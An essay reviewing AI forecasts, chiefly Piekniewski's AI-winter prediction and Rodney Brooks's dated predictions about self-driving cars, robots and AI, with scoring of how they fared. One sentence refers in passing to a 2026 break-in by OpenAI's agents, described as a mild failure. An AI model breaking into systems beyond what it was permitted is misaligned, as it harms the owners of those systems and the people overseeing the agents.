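Investment fell by about 44 percent from 2021 to 2023, which is the closest these figures come to a winter and not far short of Grunewald's threshold. But investment in start-ups of every kind fell in those years as interest rates rose, and the field didn't behave as it had in the 1970s. ChatGPT came out during the decline, in November 2022, and investment was rising again by 2024. The funding part of the forecast was therefore wrong for 2018 to 2021, nearly right for the next two years for reasons Piekniewski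 hadn't given, and has been wrong since.

Interest never fell, and NeurIPS went from accepting about 1,400 papers in 2019 to more than 5,000 in 2025. Results did not stall either, as the proofs of 2026 show. Piekniewski had also been "pretty certain" that the idea of training programs instead of writing them would fail as the expert systems of the 1980s had, whose collapse helped to cause the second winter. Trained networks now do much of the work that he thought would always need hand-written code.

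On self-driving companies, he did much better.

| Company or unit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Drive.ai | Apple took it over in June 2019, reportedly days before its money ran out |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber in effect paid another company, Aurora, to take it in December 2020 |
| Voyage | Cruise bought it in 2021 |
| Lyft's self-driving unit | Toyota bought it in 2021 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen closed it in October 2022 |
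| Cruise | California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo | It expanded, and now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel |

Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, applied the word "winter" only to the self-driving industry, and it fits, with Waymo as the large exception. In 2018, Piekniewski predicted that Google's self-driving project would last another ten years unless one of its cars killed somebody, and his prediction is holding up so far. He was gloomier in 2023, when Marcus's *I lost my license* described him as about ready to write off the whole industry.

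### Why the trouble with cars did not spread

Six weeks after Oreskovic announced a winter for self-driving cars, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both technologies used deep neural networks and made strange mistakes. A self-driving car that is right only most of the time kills people, but a chatbot that reliable is already worth paying for, because the user can often check an invented fact or ask again.

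According to Popular Science, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2018 that for self-driving cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s, the number of times a safety driver had to step in would need to fall by more than 60 percent every year. It was falling by 20 percent in some years and by less than 10 percent in others. Four years at 60 percent would remove about 97 percent of the interventions. The same improvement would take 16 years at 20 percent a year and 44 years at 8 percent. A chatbot company could sell its product at almost any stage of this improvement.

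By 2021 Piekniewski's employer, Accel Robotics, was developing automated shops, and he wrote that this work had "a completely different risk/reward profile" from driving because nobody's life depended on it. He expected AI to replace cashiers well before it replaced drivers. If AI could succeed in shops while failing on the road, its failure on the road was poor evidence about the rest of the field, but he never seems to have drawn that conclusion.

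The two problems also differ in their data. Piekniewski argued in 2019 that even half a million Teslas might not record enough of the rare situations that cause accidents, and that these situations keep changing. Piekniewski (2021), in *Farcical Self-Delusion*, made this his general objection to AI, calling it statistical and "short tailed", meaning that it handles common cases but fails on rare ones. Language has many rare cases too, but people had already written down an enormous number of them, and a model could learn from them without risking an accident.

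Investors could also give up on self-driving cars without giving up on AI. When the US government cancelled funding for machine translation in 1966, researchers in that field had few alternatives. In 2022 the richest companies could close one project and expand another that used much the same chips, methods and staff.

### The return of winter talk in 2025

Talk of an AI winter returned in late summer 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. Quillette (2025) called the disappointment "a philosophical wake-up call" and described industry insiders reluctantly giving Marcus credit. In September, 41 percent of investors in one survey thought AI stocks were in a bubble, and in October the economist Jared Bernstein argued in The New York Times that a bubble was more likely than not (*Is the AI industry in a bubble*).

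Goldman found companies stuck in "pilot purgatory", running trials of AI that never led to wider use. The consultants she interviewed disagreed about what this meant. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester thought customers were correcting inflated expectations without pulling back. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG said it was "early spring" and that sensible companies run trials before they commit money.

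No winter followed in the next fourteen months. Investors were still funding new ideas in 2026, including LeCun's, which fits poorly with Piekniewski's expectation that early funding would dry up first. The disappointment with GPT-5 was also a poor predictor of progress, since a year later AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

Piekniewski's argument about expected returns is stronger now than when he made it, because investors have so much more at stake. In November 2026, Marcus was still asking whether the industry could ever earn back the trillions, and good results in mathematics don't settle that question. But spending has grown so fast that even a crash might not resemble the AI winter of the 1970s. If Gartner's forecast for 2026 is right, spending could fall by half from that level and still be about two thirds of the firm's forecast for 2025.

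## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and their reasoning

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, nearly all with a year attached. Piekniewski, whose post came almost five months later, never said when the AI winter he predicted would come. Brooks complained that pundits could make wild claims about AI because nobody held them responsible for being right or wrong, and said that this applied to him too.

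In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks recalls promising to review his predictions every 1 January for 32 years. The last is due in 2050, just after his 95th birthday, when he expected to be too tired to argue about who had been right. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) said he would drop the long tables but continue the yearly reviews.

### The three labels

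Brooks used three kinds of date:

- NET, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before that year. He gave NET 2036 for a flying car that any US resident with enough money can buy.
- BY means that the event will have happened by that year. He gave BY 2018 for a private company's next launch of people on a sub-orbital flight.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. He gave this label to a regular hyperloop service, which would send passengers between cities in capsules through a sealed tube.

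Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together give a window. A reader who worked on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the dates marked a 50 percent chance. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" that no predicted event would happen before its NET date.

A NET date is wrong only if the event happens earlier. Brooks gave NET 2036 for flying cars going on sale, but added that they might not be on sale even by 2050, in which case his date would still be correct. Someone who thought no robot would ever match a dog could have accepted his NET date for one. These dates are therefore informative mainly when someone else has promised the event sooner. SpaceX, for instance, was planning to land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks said NET 2026, so they could not both be right.

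### The AI and robotics list

| Prediction | No earlier than | By |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | | 2017 |
| The technical press reports those limits | | 2018 |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | | 2020 |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | 2021 | |
| The press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics to measure progress | 2022 | |
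| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 | 2027 |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | 2023 in a laboratory | 2025 in use (no label) |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | |
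| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | 2040 ("I hope!") |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 | |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's as a six-year-old understands it | Not in my lifetime | |

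Brooks was much more willing to predict what machines would not do than what they would do. Four of the five predictions he labeled BY are about what people would write or agree on, and only the fifth, about robot hands, requires a machine to do something new. He later told a reader that his only worry was that he had used BY too often.

General AI is not on the list. Brooks wrote underneath that no general intelligence would suddenly appear and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning machines that each do one job. His figure of "well over 100 years" comes from the IEEE Spectrum survey of 2017. The mouse row still clearly conflicts with Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, a year before the earliest date Brooks gave for mouse-level AI.

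Brooks tried to word his predictions precisely because he expected people to claim that the events had already happened. He had recently tweeted that people first reached the Moon without machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's tracking software did use machine learning, in the form of a statistical method called Kalman filtering. Brooks disagreed because the method doesn't retain what it learns for use on later problems.

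Several of Brooks's predictions are still too vague to settle an argument. When a reader asked him to define a dexterous hand, Brooks joked, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" Another reader objected that the prediction about a dog only requires a robot to *seem* as intelligent as one, so a company could meet it with shortcuts, perhaps within five years. Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that a system's days should differ from one another, as a mouse's do, but he said he would need another post to explain it. He did suggest a measure for the "next big thing". When LeCun commented that deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed and said he meant that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention something else more often than deep learning.

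### How he chose the dates

Brooks judged how hard a technology would be by how much of it already existed. He thought reusable rockets, like electric cars, were fairly easy. The German V-2 had used the main components of a liquid-fuelled rocket 75 years earlier, jet-powered machines had been landing vertically since the 1950s, and missiles had steered with the same kind of fins since the 1970s. The hyperloop had almost nothing to build on. Its engineers would need airtight capsules with their own life support, a way for one capsule to pass a station where another had stopped, and a plan for rescuing passengers stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit.

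He drew a rough scale from such cases. Something that nobody has shown in a laboratory is a very long way off, and something that exists only as a prototype is still a long way off. Something that needs only gradual improvement on a version already in wide use may come fairly soon, if people want it.

The scale gives sensible results for rockets, but its result for general AI depends on which technology one compares it with. Brooks treated general AI like the hyperloop, as something nobody had demonstrated in any form. Someone who agreed with Sutton that general methods win as computing power grows could treat it more like the electric car, as an extension of technology companies already used, in this case neural networks. The main dispute was over which comparison was right, and the scale can't settle that.

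Brooks also thought that new technology spreads more slowly than people expect, even when it works. His example was IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet. The old system had room for only about four billion devices, so engineers defined IPv6 in 1996. The old system still carried 99 percent of traffic in 2014, and at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admitted that his own method would have predicted a complete switch by about 2010.

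IPv6 is a rather extreme case of slow adoption, because users gained little by switching and engineers kept finding ways to make the old addresses go further. ChatGPT is close to the opposite, because people could use it at once on devices they already owned. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within about two months. Brooks partly accounted for this difference in his table. He expected a good conversational agent to go from laboratory to wide use in about two years, because smart speakers were already in people's homes, but he allowed nine years between the first demonstration of a household robot and an affordable one.

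### Seven ways to get AI wrong

Brooks had explained much of this reasoning on 7 September 2017 in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. MIT Technology Review ran a version as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. The seven mistakes, in plain words, are:

1. Overestimating what a technology will do in the short run and underestimating it in the long run.
2. Treating future AI as magic, with no limits.
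3. Seeing a machine do one task well and assuming that it can do what a person who did that task well could do.
4. Being misled by words such as "learn" and "understand", which cover many different abilities.
5. Assuming that progress is exponential and will stay so.
6. Imagining, as Hollywood does, that one invention arrives in a world where nothing else has changed.
7. Expecting people to put new technology to use quickly.

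The third is the most important for general AI. Brooks's example is a person who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any of those questions. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he had made the same point about chess programs, which could beat any human player but couldn't explain to a pupil why one move was better than another.

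This accurately described the systems of the time, and was a good warning to anyone who thought AlphaGo was nearly a general AI. The examples are now dated, since current models can both caption the photograph and answer the questions about Frisbees. But the warning still applies, because models that can help mathematicians work on the Riemann hypothesis sometimes miscount the steaming mugs in a picture, a mistake a human mathematician would rarely make.

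The same reasoning applies to a machine's failures. If a person couldn't count mugs, we would rightly doubt that they could do advanced mathematics, but this inference is wrong for a machine. Brooks made something close to this mistake in the same essay. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and concluded that AI was a long way from writing better AI. He was probably right about the programs of 2017. But by early 2023 language models could write simple programs from a description, although they still lacked much of the common sense that such a student has.

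Brooks used the iPod to argue that exponential growth can stop. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once an iPod could hold anyone's whole music collection, customers stopped paying for more. Brooks added that exponential growth can also hit a physical limit, and that growth that looks exponential may never have been. He put AI in this last group, calling the success of deep learning an "isolated event" that had taken thirty years. He expected more such events but thought no law determined how often they would come.

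Brooks was right that no law determines when new ideas arrive. But in January 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased its size, data and computing power over a very wide range. They could not use this finding to predict which abilities would appear or when, and each further improvement cost several times as much as the last. Still, the finding gave companies a reason to expect progress from spending alone, a possibility Brooks left out when he described successes as rare and isolated.

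Brooks aimed his complaint about magic at people who feared general AI. When he questioned them, they told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He answered that this was a matter of faith, because nobody can refute a claim about a machine with no limits. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims a superintelligence could do anything. But if the properties of general AI are "completely unknown", as he wrote, nobody can be confident that it would be safe, either. He also quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and said he should probably be wary of it himself.

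Brooks thought the Hollywood mistake made people too afraid of a sudden disaster. He wrote that "quite annoying" and "really grumpy" machines would come first, then belligerent ones, all long before any machine wanted to destroy humanity, so people would have time to adapt. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents fits this order, since it was a fairly mild failure that came before any catastrophe. Whether people have enough time depends on how quickly one stage follows another, and Brooks was confident they would because he believed everything takes decades.

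### If it can't drive, it isn't general

Like Piekniewski, Brooks didn't believe Musk's promise of a million self-driving Teslas in 2020. He predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December that year. To count, a taxi had to operate without a safety driver, carry members of the public who chose their destination and paid for the ride, and drive on ordinary streets alongside human drivers. Anyone could check this forecast by counting, unlike most of the predictions on his AI list.

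In May 2019, in a post called "AGI Has Been Delayed", he used driving to argue about general AI:

1. A general AI could do anything that people can learn to do, including driving a car.
2. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and now ran the start-up Aurora, said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years".
3. So general AI is at least that far away, and probably much further.

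Counting from 2019, Urmson's range runs from 2049 to 2069. If the argument works, it rules out Kurzweil's 2029. But it doesn't support Brooks's other conclusion, that the experts in Ford's book were on average "wildly optimistic", because their mean date was 2099, thirty years after Urmson's range ends, and 11 of the 18 named a year later than 2069. That conclusion depends on Brooks's further belief that driving is a "very low bound" on general AI, meaning that general AI is far harder, and he gave no separate argument for this belief.

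### What Urmson was dating

Urmson's 30 to 50 years was an estimate of how long driverless cars would take to become widespread, not of when a car would first be able to drive itself. In The Verge's April 2019 interview *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by the long phase-in. That June he told Slate that Americans would see the cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and that it would take 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere", as quoted by Slashdot. He said the first few hundred or few thousand vehicles would prove that the technology worked. He had similarly told Recode in September 2017 that fleets would be on some roads within five years but would not take over completely for at least 30.

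A reader put several such quotations to Brooks in the comments. He replied that Urmson was clearly talking about level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive itself on any road at any time. The early services would be level 4, which drive without human help but only in certain places or conditions. In the Verge interview, though, Urmson spoke of levels 4 and 5 together, as the point at which a passenger could sleep in the car. The word "everywhere" better supports Brooks's reading, since a car that works everywhere has to cope with snow and narrow country lanes.

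Brooks had explained in his essay on the seven mistakes that even a perfect self-driving car would take decades to replace all the others. He wrote that many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040. If replacing the old cars takes about twenty years, Urmson's estimate of 2049 to 2069 for widespread use is compatible with a car that can drive anywhere arriving between 2029 and 2049. Brooks had therefore treated an estimate of when the cars would be widely used as an estimate of when they would be able to drive anywhere, although his own tables separated laboratory demonstrations from products.

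Urmson's dates for the start of driverless service had also moved. According to Fortune, he suggested in October 2015 that people might be able to buy a self-driving car in about four years, or around 2019, and said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a licence. His 2017 forecast implied 2022, and his 2019 forecast implied 2024. These delays support Brooks's general view that things take longer than engineers expect, and they make Urmson a doubtful authority on what will happen in fifty years.

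Using Urmson's driving forecast to set an earliest date for general AI has a further problem. General AI as Brooks defines it can't arrive before a machine that can drive, but the two could arrive almost together. Urmson presumably assumed that human engineers would do the work. If AI became good at research first, it might help solve driving much sooner, and the earliest date for general AI would then be sooner too.

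### What AI can change without driving

One reader asked whether a general AI would need to drive, since driving seemed more like a reflex than reasoning. Brooks answered that a machine that can't do something people can be taught to do is not as general as a person. That is correct under his definition, and it makes the first step of the argument true, but the definition is strict. A blind person can't drive, and nobody thinks this is evidence about whether they can run a company or prove a theorem.

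The definition matters because Brooks wrote that if general AI was a long way off, nobody could yet say anything sensible about its promise or dangers. That follows only if AI can't have large effects until a machine has every human ability, but the proofs of 2026 changed mathematical research and did not require a machine that could drive a car. AI research and attacks on computer systems also happen mostly on computers.

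Physical work does limit how much such a machine can speed up other kinds of research. A chemistry project might be half thinking and half laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent of the original time (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5), so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed. Mathematics has no such ceiling because nearly all the work is thinking.

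Brooks's case is stronger for the economy as a whole, where AI has so far had a small effect on GDP. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argued that technologies such as household electricity, air travel and container shipping each took more than fifty years of widespread use to reshape the world economy. He wrote that even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread, and gave the example of Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012.

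A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of fifty. Brooks told him it was a mistake to think "this time is different", and attributed the mistake to a wish to be alive at a special time. That explanation is a guess about the reader's motives and doesn't answer his question. Electricity needed wires to every house, and container shipping needed new ports, cranes and ships. AI needs data centres and power stations, but most of the people who would use it already have a phone or a computer. Firms still have to reorganise their work around it, as factories did around electric motors, and that may be the slowest part.

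## How Brooks's predictions have fared

As he promised, Brooks has reviewed his predictions every January, starting a year after the original post with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that after eight years they had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". That is roughly fair for cars, rockets and robots, but less convincing for software, partly because he predicted so little about it.

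### How he marks himself

Brooks colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) lists five green dates and no red ones. By January 2023 he had 14 green dates and one red, plus a blue one for Boeing, which he had expected to launch astronauts by the end of 2022.

In July 2026 Brooks judged seven more predictions early, because he thought their outcomes were already clear. He marked all six with NET dates ("no earlier than") right. For example, he had written that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, though his pessimism had greatly offended some people in 2018. The seventh, which had a BY date, was that tourist flights to the edge of space would happen more than once a week by 2026, and he admitted that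 he had been too optimistic. That left 19 predictions open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime") and none due before 2030, so he dropped the long tables.

Brooks's record compares well with that of the people he was arguing against. In 2017 he collected twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly from car company executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He judged them strictly, but some, such as a fully autonomous Audi by 2017, failed by any standard.

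Still, Brooks scores his own predictions. In a forum discussion of his review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, one commenter said that anyone who wanted a credible scorecard should use an independent forecasting site such as Metaculus. Using one would have forced him to define in advance what counted as a success, which is the source of most of the disputes below.

### Why NET dates are hard to get wrong

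Most of the predictions marked green have NET ("no earlier than") dates. In the table on cars, 15 dates are NET, three are NIML ("not in my lifetime") and only one is BY (by the given date).

If a household robot goes on sale in 2040, a prediction of NET (no earlier than) 2026 was right, even though the robot came fourteen years after that date, while a prediction of BY 2039 was wrong by only a year. New technology is usually late, so a pessimist who uses NET dates can have many predictions marked correct without knowing much about when the technology will arrive.

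Nobody can give such a forecast a proper probability score either, because a NET date doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought any later year was. Someone who expected the robot in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2200 could both have said NET 2026. At most, one can take Brooks at his word that he was "100% sure" and treat each NET date as a zero percent forecast for the years before it.

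If ten inventions were all marked NET 2030 and three arrived in 2029, Brooks's colours would show seven greens and three reds, which looks respectable. Treated as zero percent forecasts, however, the ten predictions would get a Brier score of 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30, where lower is better. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 percent every time. A forecaster who gave each invention a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2030 would score (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

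Brooks noticed part of this problem himself. He had predicted that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did. But he had thought such lanes were the sensible way to introduce the cars, and nobody turned out to be working on them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he asked whether he deserved credit, and changed the prediction's colour to show that he had been too optimistic.

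His deadlines are a better test, because a forecaster can miss them by expecting too much. By his own marking, he has now settled five dates by which a machine had to do something:

- A private company launched people on a sub-orbital flight by the end of 2018, as he predicted.
- A US rocket took people into orbit by the end of 2021, also as he predicted.
- A second US company was supposed to do the same by 2022, but Boeing took until June 2024.
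- Space tourists were supposed to be flying more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't.
- A good conversational agent was supposed to be in use in 2025, and Brooks says it isn't.

Brooks was right about two of the five predictions, and the three he got wrong were all too optimistic. That supports his claim not to be a pessimist, at least about the developments he was willing to give a deadline.

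### The AI predictions that have come due

The table compares Brooks's marks for the AI and robotics items with a separate judgement of each.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's mark | Separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about deep learning's limits | BY 2017 | Right | Right, but he wrote it on 1 January 2018, when it was already happening |
| The technical press reports the limits | BY 2018 | Right | Right |
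| The popular press runs stories that deep learning's era is over | BY 2020 | Right | Doubtful |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Impossible to score |
| The press and researchers move past the Turing test and Asimov's laws | NET 2022 | Right | Right about the date, less clearly about the change |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Half right |
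| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic | About right |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that delivers to inside the front door | NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Right | Right |

The third row is doubtful because of the evidence Brooks used. He dropped his earlier reservations and marked it green in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). According to his 2022 table, the change was that outlets such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold. That does not mean its era was over, and any newspapers that said it was were wrong.

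Brooks says he was too pessimistic in only one of his AI predictions, the one about investors, and he put this down to having written it while frustrated with venture capitalists. But his original note said that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly", so nobody can confirm that he was too pessimistic.

Brooks pointed out that press coverage of ChatGPT in 2022 hardly mentioned the Turing test. But researchers haven't entirely given it up, since in 2026 Ng named his proposed test for general AI after Turing.

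### Were language models the "next big thing"?

In reply to LeCun's comparison of deep learning to the heat engine, Brooks explained in January 2018 that he expected the "hype bubble" around deep learning to burst and something different to become the new "poster child" for the power of AI. His prediction could therefore come true if researchers found a new technique, or if people merely got excited about something else.

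Over the next few years Brooks often leaned towards the more demanding version. In January 2022 he reviewed the candidates, including the transformer and the large general models that developers adapt to particular jobs, and complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If that was all the field produced, he wrote, he would be "terribly disappointed, and probably have to give myself a bad grade". A year later he noted that many people were converging on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbols, much as Marcus had wanted. He also predicted that language models "may find a niche".

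In January 2024 Brooks announced that the next big thing had arrived in 2023, in the form of language models. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes his reminder that he had expected somebody to be working on it already in 2018 and to have probably published papers. He was right about that part, since the transformer paper had come out in June 2017.

But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. He had said that this sort of result would earn him a bad grade. Because he said so before he knew the outcome, it is a better standard than anything he wrote afterwards. If the prediction is about a new technique, it hasn't come true yet, though he has until the end of 2027.

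Brooks did much better at predicting the excitement. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month before the start of the period he had predicted, and became a sensation in 2023. He says he was lucky with the date. But he had also expected the old bubble to burst, and ChatGPT made it far bigger instead. He correctly predicted that AI would have a new focus of excitement by about 2023, but so far he has been wrong that it would be something other than deep learning.

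He also kept underrating what he now takes credit for predicting. He called GPT-3 an overhyped stupidity in January 2021, and a year later he wrote that large language models were "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him telling readers in January 2024 to get their thick coats, because another AI winter might be just around the corner. He said only that it might be, so the prediction can't be refuted, but nearly three years later the winter hasn't come.

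### The conversational agent

Brooks is arguably too hard on himself about his prediction of a conversational agent. In January 2024 he accepted that people could now talk to ChatGPT aloud and that it didn't easily fall into repeated patterns, which was one of his two requirements. But it failed the other, long-term context, because it retained only the text of the current conversation.

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that could store notes about a user, and from April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on the user's earlier conversations. This memory is fairly close to the "side mechanism" that Brooks said in January 2026 would be necessary. He still marked the prediction as too optimistic, because he wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

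That is a reasonable requirement, but Brooks did not include it in his 2018 prediction. By the original wording, 2025 looks about right, even if the memory is patchy. Brooks sets a high standard for what counts as a machine really doing something. He loses a point for it here, but it makes his "no earlier than" (NET) dates harder to prove wrong.

### Two dates for the first driverless taxi

Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service, possibly with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day, would first operate in a major US city no earlier than (NET) 2022. The original post and the scorecards of January 2020 and January 2021 all give that date. The tables from January 2022 onward give NET 2021, although Brooks (2025) wrote in his seventh review that he had not changed the text of the first three columns, which include the date, since 2018.

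The changed date is probably a copying mistake. The row for driverless motorway lanes also has NET 2021, and the text of the January 2022 scorecard has a wrong date for a spaceflight prediction too. The change didn't affect Brooks's mark. He called the prediction correct in January 2022 because he judged that no such service had started in any meaningful way, and if that is true, the prediction was correct with either date.

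Whether it is true depends on whether Waymo's taxi service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, counts. The service opened to the public with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, early enough to contradict either date. Brooks gave several reasons for not counting it. One was that the taxis didn't run in the rain, which is a poor reason because his prediction allowed for limits on weather. Another was that people monitored the cars remotely. Brooks had been saying since January 2019 that this would disqualify a service, but the 2018 post doesn't mention it.

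Brooks's other two reasons are better than his argument about remote helpers, and they are enough to make the prediction right. Chandler is the 84th largest city in the United States, so few people would call it major. Brooks had also said in 2018 that his milestones for driverless cars were about viable businesses, not demonstrations.

### Waymo and the prediction for 2032

The remote helpers matter much more for a later prediction. Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose where to get in and out, even if only in part of a city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

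Brooks introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself wrong. It covers cases where a company seems to have delivered what it promised but people are quietly helping the machine. Waymo's remote staff answer questions and give instructions, such as telling a car to go around a lorry that isn't going to move, but they don't steer or brake. Brooks adds that other people answer passengers' calls, and that gig workers go out to shut doors customers have left open.

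A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that Waymo's cars depend on human help. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, which a human driver would not need. They encountered more than 7,000 dead lights that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

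However, Brooks did not mention remote help in his 2018 prediction. Waymo told him that it had provided four million rides in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it operated in five US cities. The help is also hard to notice from inside a car. Brooks took three rides with Waymo's rival Cruise in 2022 and described the service as "truly driverless". He changed his mind only after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. One commenter in the forum discussion complained that Brooks's standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

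How much the help matters depends on how often the cars need it. Brooks cites reports that they need it every mile or two, while the same commenter had heard that they go more than 100 miles between requests. Suppose a taxi averages 12 miles an hour and each request takes 20 seconds. At one request every two miles, the car needs 20 seconds of help every ten minutes, so one person could look after 30 cars. At one every 100 miles, one person could look after 1,500. Waymo would need more staff than that during a power cut, but in both cases it has removed most of the drivers, which was the economic reason for making taxis driverless.

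Brooks has two better defences than remote help. First, passengers can't choose exactly where to stop. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complained that the car picked the meeting place and rarely dropped him right at his house. Second, Waymo may not meet his rule about viable businesses. He puts its revenue at about $350 million a year, but the company has spent billions.

Even so, he hasn't been consistent. In July 2026 he reviewed another row, which gave NET 2028 for driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, and said he would now count services like Waymo's because the world had changed. Counting them put that prediction at little risk, since Waymo planned to reach only ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have needed to quintuple that in a year. If the same rule applies to the NET 2032 row, most of his defence fails. The fairest assessment is that he was too pessimistic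 by about eight years, unless Waymo's business turns out not to be viable.

Brooks was still right that driverless cars would spread slowly. According to Brooks, Waymo stopped using motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and its cars helped cause an hours-long traffic jam across the north of San Francisco on 4 July. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service. Tesla still had people in its taxis or following behind them.

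### The robots of late 2026

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up best. By July 2026 he had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. He wrote that companies showed humanoid robots in "homes" that were really film sets, with wide clear walkways and nobody else around. He also found no robot that could reliably do even one task in the physical care of an elderly person, such as helping someone out of bed. He regretted this, because he had hoped that population ageing would lead governments to fund the research.

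In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The result is encouraging, since most humanoid robots had not done real work in a factory, but it doesn't contradict Brooks's predicted dates. It was a proof of concept, and a production line is much tidier than a home.

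Brooks would also say that 96 percent is too low. His rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine. If the 96 percent applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would get 40 wrong, compared with one at 99.9 percent. The rule is based only on his experience and may not hold for robots that learn in new ways.

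In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This counts against Brooks's 2018 forecast of "point solutions", since the same model can also write software. It is little evidence of when a robot will help anyone out of bed, because a simulation doesn't address Brooks's complaint in January that the usual training methods ignore the weight and force of a physical body and treat robots like characters in video games.

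### What the list left out

"Point solutions" was probably the most important AI forecast in Brooks's 2018 post, but he didn't put it in a table or give it a date. His AI table has nothing about mathematics, programming or scientific research. He could therefore score well on it and still miss most of what AI turned out to be good at, including proving famous conjectures in 2026.

Brooks's yearly comments cover some of what the table leaves out, and they are less impressive. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded in predicting the shapes of proteins, for which two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize. Yet in January 2021 Brooks wrote that AI had reached no big milestones in 2020, and that in thirty years people probably wouldn't be looking back fondly on that year's advances.

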